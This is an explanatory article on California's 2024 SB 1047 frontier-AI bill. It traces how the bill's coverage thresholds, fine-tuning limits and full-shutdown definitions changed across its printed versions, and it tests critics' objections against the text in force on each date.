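# Objections to earlier versions of California's SB 1047 and the attempts to keep up with its changing text

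## The bill, its twelve printed versions and how to date an objection

California's Senate Bill 1047, or SB 1047, would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Its formal name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature printed twelve versions of the bill, and people kept arguing about provisions that had already been changed or removed.

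The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and more than $100 million of computing power, to train. The developer of such a model would have had to secure it against theft and misuse before training began, build in the ability to shut it down, and publish a written safety plan with trade secrets and dangerous details blacked out. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe, and could not have released it while an unreasonable risk of one remained. The developer would also have had to undergo an outside audit every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of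 the training compute for a first violation that did harm or threatened it imminently, and up to 30 percent for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and planned a public cluster called CalCompute.

Three advocacy groups promoted the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the trade associations against the bill. OpenAI later opposed it too, as did the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, supported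 it.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's list of actions on the bill (2024). The two Senate votes were on very different texts. The May version had no cost floor and included an exemption that the Assembly later removed, so the fall from 32 ayes to 30 is poor evidence of how support for any single version changed. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. The legislature did not override the veto.

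### The terms

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and an outside group that promotes it is a sponsor. Wiener was SB 1047's author, and the three advocacy groups were its sponsors. Writers from elsewhere often call the legislator the sponsor, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* did with Wiener, so a description of the bill attributed to its "sponsor" may be Wiener's or an advocacy group's.

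The bill's duties fell on developers of a covered model, meaning a model large enough to meet a definition that changed several times. Every version measured size by training compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the bill's main threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new data, raised an awkward question because people who had nothing to do with the original model might do it. A covered model derivative is a copy or modified copy that does not count as a new covered model. Prints before 20 June used the term "derivative model".

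The bill addressed catastrophic harms: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, crimes on the same scale by a model acting on its own, and other threats of comparable severity. At first the bill listed these harms in its definition of "hazardous capability", a model's capacity to enable them when they would be significantly harder to cause without it. It defined "critical harm" only by reference to that list. From 20 June the list was in the definition of "critical harm", and "hazardous capability" was no longer defined, though the drafters overlooked a few uses of the term. The California Legislature's print of 3 July, for example, still had developers describing how a model might "generate hazardous capabilities".

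Developers had to build in a full shutdown, meaning the ability to stop a model from running. Critics called this a kill switch, and much of the dispute was over whose copies of the model it covered. The limited duty exemption freed a developer from most of the duties for a model if the developer could show, to the bill's standard, that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The Assembly removed this exemption in June.

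The bill's safety standard changed in August from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and the two phrases are easy to confuse. Until then, developers had to provide reasonable assurance that their models posed no unreasonable risk. The bill's only explanation of that phrase, added on 5 June, was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". From August, developers had to take reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, which means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created to receive developers' certifications and issue guidance. The bill had placed the division in the Department of Technology at first and in the Government Operations Agency from 20 June.

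### The twelve versions

LegiScan's list of the bill's texts (2024) gives the dates of the twelve versions, and FastDemocracy's list of actions shows how each change came about. Only the prints show what changed. An amended California print shows deleted words in strikeout and added words in italics, so a single print documents two versions. For instance, the California Legislature's print of 8 April preserves wording from 20 March, and its print of 5 June preserves wording from 16 May.

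| Date in 2024 | Route | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | Covers models above 10^26 FLOP or of similar performance; developers must decide before training whether they can make a "positive safety determination" |
| 20 March | Author's amendments, Senate | "Systems" becomes "Models" in the act's name; new wording for the test of similar performance |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | The words "in 2024" drop out of the main 10^26 test |
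| 16 April | Author's amendments, Senate | "Positive safety determination" becomes "limited duty exemption", and seeking it becomes optional |
| 30 April | Author's amendments, Senate | Definitions of covered model, derivative, exemption and full shutdown stay as they were |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | The same definitions stay; by now a safety incident no longer needs "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" |
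| 5 June | Author's amendments, Assembly | $100 million cost floor; limit on fine-tuning; narrower full shutdown; "reasonable assurance" as the test for the exemption |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Exemption removed; fixed compute limit for fine-tuning; new Board of Frontier Models above the Division |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Critical harm redefined; yearly audits from 2028; enforcement and whistleblower sections rewritten |
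| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Reasonable care; no Frontier Model Division, no perjury; narrower penalties; $10 million floor for fine-tuning; audits from 2026 |
| 22 August | Assembly floor | Independence rules and an eight-year limit for board members |
| 3 September | Enrolled | Clean copy of the 22 August text for the governor |

The changes came in clusters. The definition of full shutdown was the same from 7 February until 4 June, and the definition of a covered model was the same from 8 April until 4 June, so for those clauses it hardly matters which spring version a critic read. Then three prints in four weeks changed almost everything people had been arguing about. The 3 July print stood for 47 days, longer than any other, which gave critics most of the summer to write against it before the August amendments. The 19 August print that replaced it lasted three days.

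Even the official documents could lag slightly behind the bill's text. The February print, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had "Systems" in its name. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April hearing already used "Models Act", as the amended text did. But the heading of the official summary at the front of the bill still had "Systems" on 8 April and was not corrected until the 16 April print.

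Copies on other websites are riskier, because many of them lose the strikeout and italics that separate old words from new. In a plain copy of the California Legislature's print of 16 April, the bill would "require authorize" a developer to make a determination, with no sign that "authorize" has replaced "require". A hurried reader, or a program that collects text, can easily quote a deleted duty as if it were still in the bill. The enrolled text has no deletions, so a plain copy such as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) is safe in this respect, but it doesn't help with anything written in May.

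### How a California bill changes

SB 1047 changed by three routes, the quickest of which is author's amendments. The author gives the committee a revised text before its hearing, the full house adopts it as a formality, and the bill returns to the same committee for the hearing. Wiener did this four times, on 20 March, 16 April, 30 April and 5 June, and each time the house amended the text the same day the committee sent it back to the floor.

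When a committee amends a bill, it votes that the bill "do pass as amended", and the house must then read the bill a second time and adopt the amendments before they become part of the text. Five of the versions came about this way. The amended text came six days after the committee's vote in April, the same day in May, two days after in June, one day after in July and four days after in August. The remaining route is amendment on the floor, during the last stage before a final vote, and the Assembly used it once, on 22 August.

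These labels describe procedure and don't reliably show who wanted a change. The sponsors called the August changes author amendments, and Wiener agreed to them and presented them as his own, but the legislature recorded them as amendments from the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

Committee staff write an analysis of a bill before each hearing. It is often the most readable account of the bill, but it can describe changes that are not yet in the official text. The privacy committee's analysis for 18 June is labelled both "As Amended June 5, 2024" and "AS PROPOSED TO BE AMENDED". It describes the bill as it would stand if the committee adopted its own amendments, which would remove the exemption and put a board in charge of the Frontier Model Division. The official text that day still included the exemption and did not provide for a board.

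The same analysis described "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception" about the bill and offered corrections, some of which also relied on text not yet in print. To reassure open-source developers, it stated that the shutdown duty applied only to models that a developer controlled, summarising a definition that was printed two days later. A critic who disagreed on 18 June might therefore have been quoting the official text accurately.

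### The gap between announcement and print

The problem was greatest in August. On 7 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. On 15 August it voted 11–3 to pass the bill with amendments. Calvin summarized the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he was senior policy counsel. The overview lists the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, the move to reasonable care and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, among other changes. For the full amendments it refers readers to the bill's text, "which will be updated in the coming days".

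The Assembly adopted the amendments on Monday 19 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for that day notes that the Chief Clerk kept all the amendments under consideration on file and would supply them on request. But most people read the bill on the website, which from Thursday to Monday still showed the 3 July print, with the Division, the perjury clause and reasonable assurance all in place, while news reports said these had been removed.

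Someone who attacked the perjury clause on Friday 16 August was therefore right about the official text but not up to date with the announced changes. It seems fairest to judge such a statement by the latest official text the legislature had published by then, and to note separately that an announcement was already out. This is partly because the announcement was a promise that the house had yet to act on, and partly because summaries leave things out. Calvin's overview covers new rules for auditors but does not mention that the yearly audits would now begin in 2026 rather than in 2028, the date in the 3 July print. That change made the bill stricter.

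### Testing an objection

Dating an objection takes four steps.

1. Find the date on which the person made the statement. For a letter this is the date at its head, and for an article that someone reposts it is the date of the original, with the repost as a separate statement.
2. Find the version in print that day.
3. Find the clause that the objection concerns, and read it in that version with the deleted words left out.
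4. If the clause has changed since the objection first appeared, decide whether the change answers it.

The first three steps are clerical, but a summary for clients by the law firm DLA Piper shows how much they can settle. *California's SB-1047* (2024), dated 20 February, correctly stated that the bill "mandates developers to make certain safety determinations before training AI models". Under the version then in print, dated 7 February, a developer "shall determine" whether it could make a positive safety determination. On 16 April "shall" was changed to "may", so anyone who relied on the summary in May would have repeated a claim that was no longer true.

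The fourth step takes judgement, and people can reasonably disagree about it. An amendment may replace the words a critic quoted without addressing the worry behind them. For example, the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" answered the objection that courts had little experience with the first standard. It did less to answer the objection that nobody can foresee what strangers will do with a general-purpose model, since the developer has to think about those strangers under either standard. So an objection needs to be stated in full, with its reason, before anyone declares it answered.

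A statement's accuracy also depends on which version it claims to describe. A critic can write in July that the April text was badly drafted without being wrong about the current bill, but would be wrong to describe an April provision in the present tense if it had since been changed or removed.

Four results are possible. The examples that follow are invented.

An objection is overtaken if it fitted an earlier version of the bill but no longer fits the version in print when someone makes or repeats it. Suppose a columnist complains on 10 July that the limited duty exemption is so narrow that no developer will dare to claim it. That was a fair point to argue in May, but the version now in print is that of 3 July, and the bill has had no such exemption since 20 June.

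An objection is partly overtaken if the amendment removed some of its basis and left the rest. On 1 September, for example, the head of a start-up objected that a new Frontier Model Division could change the definition of a covered model by regulation. An amendment had removed the Division on 19 August. The objection named the wrong office, but the complaint was still real because the bill kept the power to reset the compute thresholds. The Government Operations Agency would have held that power, subject to the approval of the Board of Frontier Models.

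An objection still applies if the clause it concerns has not changed, or has changed in ways that don't affect the objection. A trade group says in March that the bill never defines "unreasonable risk", although a developer's right to release a model depends on it, and repeats this in a letter of 25 August. The legislature has printed eleven versions by then, but the latest still does not define the phrase, so the objection is still accurate.

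Some objections are wrong for every version of the bill. For example, a post claiming that SB 1047 would ban the training of models above 10^26 FLOP is wrong whatever its date between February and September. Every version imposed duties on developers of models that size, and forbade them to go ahead only if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

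## Which models were covered: the cost floor and the fine-tuning limit

The definition of a covered model determined who had to comply with SB 1047's main duties. From 8 April to 4 June, a model was covered if it met either of two tests, which appear as deleted text in the California Legislature's print of 5 June. A model met the compute test if its training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". It met the performance test if its developer had used enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance", on common benchmarks, to a model trained above 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The February and March prints had the same two tests in different words.

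The bill included a performance test because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute, so a threshold that counts only compute lets through stronger models every year. The performance test countered this by comparing new models with those of 2024. If a developer in 2027 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using a quarter of the compute, the new model would still be covered. Ryan Greenblatt's LessWrong post *Thoughts on SB 1047* described the compute and performance tests together as one of the bill's ways of targeting models that could do massive harm. MultiState reported that critics worried the performance test would eventually bring smaller models with similar general capability under the bill. Until 20 June, the developer of such a model could at least have sought the limited duty exemption.

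### The cost floor

The 5 June version of the bill dropped the performance test and added a cost condition to the compute test. Training still had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, but a model was now covered only if "the cost of that quantity of computing power would exceed one hundred million dollars". Developers had to calculate this cost from average market prices for cloud computing, not from what they had actually paid, and to exclude salaries and data. From 2026 the $100 million threshold would rise with Californian consumer prices. The 20 June amendments based the calculation on prices at the start of training, so a developer could determine whether a model was covered before the run began.

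Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, a critical reading of the bill, attributed the $100 million threshold to the 3 July version, but it had first appeared four weeks earlier.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the legislature set the floor to keep the bill from reaching smaller companies, which would eventually be able to afford 10^26 FLOP as computing got cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the floor did serious damage, also because computing gets cheaper. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), he called it "The Big Flip" and wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further."

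Mowshowitz took two rough estimates of the price of 10^26 FLOP from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic: $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At $110 million, the $100 million cost floor excludes no models, because any run above 10^26 FLOP already costs more than that. At $70 million, a run has to reach 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP before it costs $100 million, so models trained with between 10^26 FLOP and that amount are not covered. If 10^26 FLOP costs p million dollars and p is below 100, a covered model has to take more than 10^26 × 100/p FLOP. The effective threshold is therefore about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP at $35 million, half the lower estimate, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP at $20 million.

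So one of the two estimates was already below the floor when the legislature printed it, and Clark expected the next generation of chips to cut the price much further. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that summarised the July text for its clients, put the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million and also called the dollar figure the one to watch. As compute gets cheaper, larger models fall below the floor, and better algorithms make those models more capable for their size. Under the spring definition, better algorithms had brought more models under the bill.

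Mowshowitz hoped that none of this would matter much in practice, because the largest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a run. A model that cost $100 million in 2026 would then come after a bigger one that the bill already covered. The developer of the cheaper model could also have claimed the limited duty exemption, so staying outside the definition would have spared it only some paperwork. But the Assembly removed that exemption two weeks later, on 20 June. After that, only the cost floor could exempt a model above 10^26 FLOP from the full set of duties, whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

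The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also raised this problem, writing that the legislature might have to change the floor if 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved widely capable of critical harm. Only the legislature could make that change, because the June amendments let the Frontier Model Division reset the compute figure from 2027 but not the dollar figure.

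Brookings and Mowshowitz agree on how the cost floor works but disagree about whether it is a good thing. A floor in dollars directly spares companies that can't afford compliance staff. It is a poor way to catch models that could help someone build a weapon, because a given model is equally dangerous whether it cost $20 million or $110 million. If the bill's aim is to catch those models, Mowshowitz is right that the change weakened it. Whichever aim one prefers, the floor was a large concession to the critics, and from 5 June it was no longer accurate to say that the bill's duties would fall on a developer who trained small models from scratch.

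### Changes to someone else's model

The other half of the definition deals with people who start from a model somebody else trained. The spring text had a real defect here, because a copy remained a derivative no matter how much someone changed it. Until June, a derivative model included any "modified or unmodified copy" of another model, and the only exclusion was for "an entirely independently trained" one.

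Suppose a company released the weights of a covered model, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. If a stranger then trained the model further, using ten times the compute the company had used, the result would still be a derivative of the company's model. Most of the duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives, so the stranger would have few of them. The company, however, would have to put safeguards in place to stop people from turning its model into a derivative that caused a critical harm. Brookings mostly addresses false claims about the bill, but it lists this as a genuine problem with the 16 May version, under which a developer "could alter another's model indefinitely without transferring liability".

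Developers could also try to avoid the duties under this definition by building on an open model instead of training one from scratch. The privacy committee found an even simpler loophole, which remained in the 5 June print. A developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to different hardware, and argue that the copy was a derivative and so exempt.

Under the 5 June amendments, a model no longer counted as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with "greater than 25 percent" of the compute used to train the original. Mowshowitz, who had proposed something very close to this, called it "The Big Fix". Whoever did that much fine-tuning became responsible for the model. With less fine-tuning, the original developer remained responsible, having done most of the work. Some people thought any fine-tuning should end the original developer's responsibility. Mowshowitz replied that this would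 leave open models with no rules, since a developer could add safety measures that anyone could easily remove.

Because the fine-tuning limit was a percentage, anyone fine-tuning a model needed to know how much compute had gone into the original. The same print therefore required developers to give out enough information for others to tell whether they had crossed the limit. A heavily fine-tuned model was no longer a derivative, but the bill did not state whether the original training compute counted towards the new model's 10^26 FLOP threshold. If it did not, there might be nobody responsible for a model made by fine-tuning one just above the threshold with 30 percent of its original compute.

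On 20 June the Assembly closed that gap by replacing the percentage with a fixed number. The definition of a covered model now expressly included one created by "fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tunes below that limit were covered model derivatives, as were unmodified copies, copies with other changes after training, and copies combined with other software. The amendments made the original developer responsible for both its covered model and the derivatives, which closed the loophole of copying a model to new hardware. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could change the fine-tuning limit by regulation; otherwise the existing limit would remain.

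The committee that proposed the number was not confident in it. For a model just above 10^26 FLOP, the number left the original developer answerable for changes that used up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear" anyone could guarantee safety over that range. According to leaked specifications, which the committee treated with some caution, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The committee compared this with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. It put those examples at about 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. The comparison suggests that compute is a weak guide to how much fine-tuning matters, although a change in behaviour is not the same as a new ability to do harm.

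No fine-tuning limit could satisfy everyone, because lowering it shifts duties from the original developer to more of the people who fine-tune the model, and raising it leaves the developer answerable for more of what other people do with the model.

### The $10 million floor

The August amendments favored those who fine-tune. Starting with the 19 August version of the bill, a fine-tuned model was a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars" at market prices. Calvin, for the sponsors, said this threshold was permanent and no government agency could change it. The amendments also addressed the worry that an open model may have already had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before someone downloads it. According to Calvin, a person had obligations only if they did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning alone, and the common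 law would stop people from splitting up a run to stay under the threshold.

At 2024 prices, the new $10 million floor had no effect. Clark estimated that 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost between $21 million and $33 million, so anyone who crossed the compute limit would already have spent well over $10 million. The floor would matter once 10^26 FLOP cost less than about $33 million, or if the state lowered the compute limit after 2027.

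Short summaries tended to leave out the compute limit. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* said that, apart from rules on computing clusters and some whistleblower rules, the law did not apply to people unless they spent $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. This was accurate, since those who spent less were exempt from the rest of the law. Brookings described covered models as including those altered by fine-tuning "for over $10 million", which makes the bill sound slightly broader than it was. A $15 million fine-tune that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP would not have qualified because it fell below the compute limit.

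In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the clause on derivatives covers a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but only if it meets the same condition that the cost exceed $10 million. Under a literal reading, most ordinary fine-tunes would cost too little to count even as derivatives, and the original developer's duties about derivatives would not cover them unless another part of the definition applied, such as the one for copies combined with other software. This looks like an error in the August drafting, with the cost condition pasted into both places, and a court might well have read the clause differently.

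### Three cases

The table applies each version to three invented cases. In the first, a developer trains a new model above 10^26 FLOP for $60 million. In the other two, someone with no connection to the original developer fine-tunes a covered model that took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million at the time.

| Prints | $60 million training run above 10^26 FLOP | Fine-tune of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Fine-tune of 4 × 10^25 FLOP costing $8 million |
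|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 16 May (six prints) | Covered | Derivative; original developer responsible | Derivative; original developer responsible |
| 5 June | Not covered | Derivative, at 13 percent of the original compute | Not a derivative, at 27 percent; probably a covered model of the person who fine-tuned it |
| 20 June and 3 July | Not covered | Derivative | New covered model; the person who fine-tuned it is a developer |
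| 19 August, 22 August and 3 September | Not covered | Derivative, if it cost more than $10 million | Not a covered model and, read literally, not a derivative under the fine-tuning clause |

The $60 million run was covered until 5 June, when it became fully exempt, and its status did not change again. An objection on its developer's behalf that was sound on 4 June was therefore out of date the next day.

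The smaller fine-tune's treatment hardly changes between versions. Its maker never takes on a developer's safety duties, because even 25 percent of the smallest possible covered model is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At Clark's prices it would cost $14 million to $22 million, which keeps it a derivative under the August version too.

The larger example has a different result in every row. The 5 June result depends on the size of the original model, since the example would have remained a derivative if the base model had used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP or more. It also depends on reading the compute test to include the original training. The example's $8 million price is unrealistic for 2024, when 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost at least $28 million. That price would be possible only once the cost of 10^26 FLOP had fallen to $20 million. But a law has to work for later years too, and this is the case in which the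 July text could have put a small company under duties that the bill's supporters said would fall only on the largest developers.

### Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August

In a letter of 1 July, Wiener told critics that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, replied on 2 August that this was incorrect and that "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". The version of the bill then in print was dated 3 July.

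The firm was right on the narrow point that the July text had a compute limit for fine-tuning and no dollar floor. Orrick (2024), a law firm, had described the text the same way on 19 July. Wiener was not the only one to leave this out. The privacy committee had written, in a passage meant to clear up misconceptions, that the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train", although its own proposed text covered large fine-tunes at any price.

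The gap was small in August 2024. The model being fine-tuned had to be a covered model already, so someone had spent $100 million on the original model, and the fine-tuning itself would have cost at least $21 million. The gap would have grown as compute prices fell. At $20 million per 10^26 FLOP, reaching the same limit would cost $6 million. From 2027, the Division could also have lowered the limit, with no minimum dollar cost for fine-tuning. At a hypothetical limit of 10^24 FLOP, a fine-tune would cost about $1 million at 2024 prices, and the committee's comparison of tokens could have been used to argue for a limit that low.

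Andreessen Horowitz then overstated the bill's reach when it wrote that covered model derivatives had no threshold of either kind, and that in practice anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. Any change other than fine-tuning, however slight, did make a copy a derivative, but making a derivative did not make anyone a developer. Since 20 June the bill had defined a developer as a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning above the limit. A start-up that connected a covered model to its own software, or fine-tuned it on a few thousand customer emails, did not meet that definition, so the duties concerning its version stayed with the original developer.

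The claim would have been slightly better supported in the spring. Until 20 June, the bill defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, which could include someone who modifies one. Even then, the bill excluded end-users and application developers who used other people's models, and it exempted derivatives from most duties. The firm cited section numbers from the July text, so it had access to the newer definition.

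The letter's evidence on how many models exceeded the limit was even weaker. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and, as likely, GPT-4. Those figures cover each model's entire training, while the limit applied only to compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. No such model existed yet. Foley & Lardner put the largest known training run, Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the main threshold. The firm also argued that early-stage start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million, citing how much money the start-ups had raised. But the bill counted the compute for a single model, and a company that raises $100 million has not necessarily spent it on one training run.

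In its letter, the firm argued that because of Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. The argument held for fine-tuning, which had no cost floor, but not for models trained from scratch. Those were covered only if their training cost was above the floor, so cheaper chips would have removed models from coverage.

The firm also complained that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the Division when it reset the thresholds. The June amendments had required any new definition to reflect technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The bill therefore did limit the Division, though the limits were soft and a firm could fairly doubt that they would hold.

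Brookings later listed the "regardless of training costs" sentence as a misrepresentation and blamed a misreading of "developer". That explanation fits the claim about people who modify a model in any way, but not the sentence Brookings quoted, which was accurate about fine-tuning costs under the July text. By the time Brookings published, on 27 September, the legislature had added a cost floor for fine-tuning, and the difference was easy to overlook.

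From 19 August, the accurate part of the objection no longer applied. Anyone who spent $10 million or less on fine-tuning was outside the definition of a developer, and neither cheaper compute nor a new regulation could change that. The amendment could not settle the firm's concern for start-ups that rely on other companies' models. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives of its model, and it might respond by restricting who could have the weights or what they could do with them. A start-up with no duties under the bill could lose the use of a model that way.

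## The full shutdown requirement and openly released models

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown of it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can do this by turning the model off, but a company that publishes the weights cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Those copies can run on machines with no connection to the company, and users could edit the software to remove any built-in shutdown switch.

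The effect of the shutdown duty on open models therefore depended on whose copies it covered. If it covered downloaded copies, no developer could have released a covered model's weights and still complied, so SB 1047 would in effect have banned open models of that size. If it covered only copies the developer controlled, publishing the weights would not have made the duty harder to meet. The bill had four successive definitions of "full shutdown", and they did not all cover the same copies.

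### Four definitions

The first definition stood from 7 February to 4 June. The California Legislature's print of 8 April defines a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and all its copies and derivatives, on any machine in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The definition does not identify this person. The same section defines a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so on a literal reading a developer had to be able to stop copies on everyone's computers.

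A milder reading, which nothing in the definition suggested, takes "a person" to mean whoever has the duty to shut the model down. The drafters may have wanted one phrase that fitted both developers and operators of computing clusters, who had a shutdown duty of their own by June. But the bill's wording supported critics who objected in May that nobody can switch off a stranger's laptop. The main way for a developer to avoid the shutdown duty was to have a model that qualified for the limited duty exemption.

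The 5 June amendments replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster", so a full shutdown no longer included copies on a stranger's own machines. That change alone would still have covered downloaded copies that strangers ran in a rented data centre, because the cluster operator had possession of those computers. Under a second new clause in the California Legislature's print of 5 June, a full shutdown did not include stopping a model that people had received under a license that "was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not negotiated separately.

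The exclusion in the 5 June definition was hard to follow because it used two negatives to describe the kind of licence that comes with an open download, where the developer posts the terms and anyone who accepts them gets the weights. It may also have excluded too much. Users of a commercial chatbot don't negotiate its terms of service either, so a literal reading could have freed a company from having to be able to shut down its own most popular product. Still, the definition was about as favourable as open developers could have hoped.

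The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition two weeks later. In the version printed on 20 June, a full shutdown meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". This version also dropped the clause on licences. The committee wanted to exclude derivatives beyond a developer's control, and to simplify the wording so that developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself.

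The committee meant its rewrite to reassure open-source developers, but it gave them a new argument against the bill. The 5 June version had limited whose computers counted, both for the model and for all its copies. In the rewrite, the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and the second item was "a covered model", regardless of who had it.

The strength of the critics' argument depends on whether a downloaded copy is a covered model or a derivative. The same amendments listed "an unmodified copy of a covered model" first among the derivatives. Under that definition, a download is a derivative, and the original developer has no duty to shut it down once someone else controls it. The critics' reading requires the download to be a covered model as well, which is possible because a copy is also a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. But if every copy counted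 as a covered model, the control condition would never matter for unmodified copies, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect. The committee's reading was better, but readers had to combine two definitions to reach it, whereas the critics' reading required only one line.

The August amendments fixed this problem by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer", the wording in the California Legislature's enrolled text. They also replaced "any of the following" with "all of the following". Under the June wording, a developer able to stop a training run could have argued that this alone was a full shutdown.

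| Prints | What the developer had to be able to stop | A copy that a stranger has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 16 May | All copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Included, read literally |
| 5 June | Copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under licences that nobody negotiated | Not included |
| 20 June and 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives controlled by a developer | Probably not included, but arguable |
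| August and September | Training, and covered models and derivatives controlled by a developer | Not included |

The objection that the bill required a kill switch in open models was therefore strong in May, weak in early June, arguable again from 20 June and wrong by the end of August. A drafting slip strengthened it for two months, whereas objections usually only weaken as a legislature amends a bill to meet them.

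Brookings writes that versions before 20 June had "unambiguously required developer control". That fairly describes the 5 June print, which was current for 15 days, but not the earlier prints, where the person in control could be anyone. The claim makes the spring critics look more careless than they were.

### The Chamber of Commerce in June

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would impede developers from open-sourcing their models, because they had to build in full shutdown capabilities and might be liable for later uses they could not control. The privacy committee quoted this objection in its analysis for its hearing on 18 June. The Chamber acknowledged that recent amendments "seemingly seek to narrow" the shutdown duty, but called the exclusions needlessly hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

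The Chamber was clearly writing about the 5 June print, which was still the official text on the day of the hearing. Its complaint about the drafting was sound, and an error in its quotation of the clause helps to show this. In the privacy committee's reproduction of the quotation, the exclusion applies to a licence "that was not created by the licensor", but the bill said "granted". The wrong verb makes the clause seem to be about who wrote the licence, when it was about whether the developer chose who could have one.

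The claim that the exclusions were insufficient is much weaker. The two June changes covered downloads on private machines and in data centres, and the Chamber did not describe a case they missed. Its point about liability for other people's uses was a separate objection. Narrowing the definition of a shutdown could not resolve it, because developers still had to put safeguards in place against people using their models, or derivatives of them, to cause a critical harm. Overall, the June changes answered part of the Chamber's objection.

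The committee agreed that the shutdown duty had been "a source of constant consternation" for open-source developers and offered its rewrite as the answer. It wrote that they could "rest easy" because the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". That was what the committee intended, but two days later its wording gave the Chamber a better case than the Chamber had when it wrote its letter.

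### Andreessen Horowitz on 2 August

In his letter of 1 July to Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) rejected the claim that the kill switch and the safety tests could amount to a ban on open-source development. The official text at the time was the 20 June print. Wiener wrote that the shutdown provision "only applies to models within the control of the developer" and that he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled. He added that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

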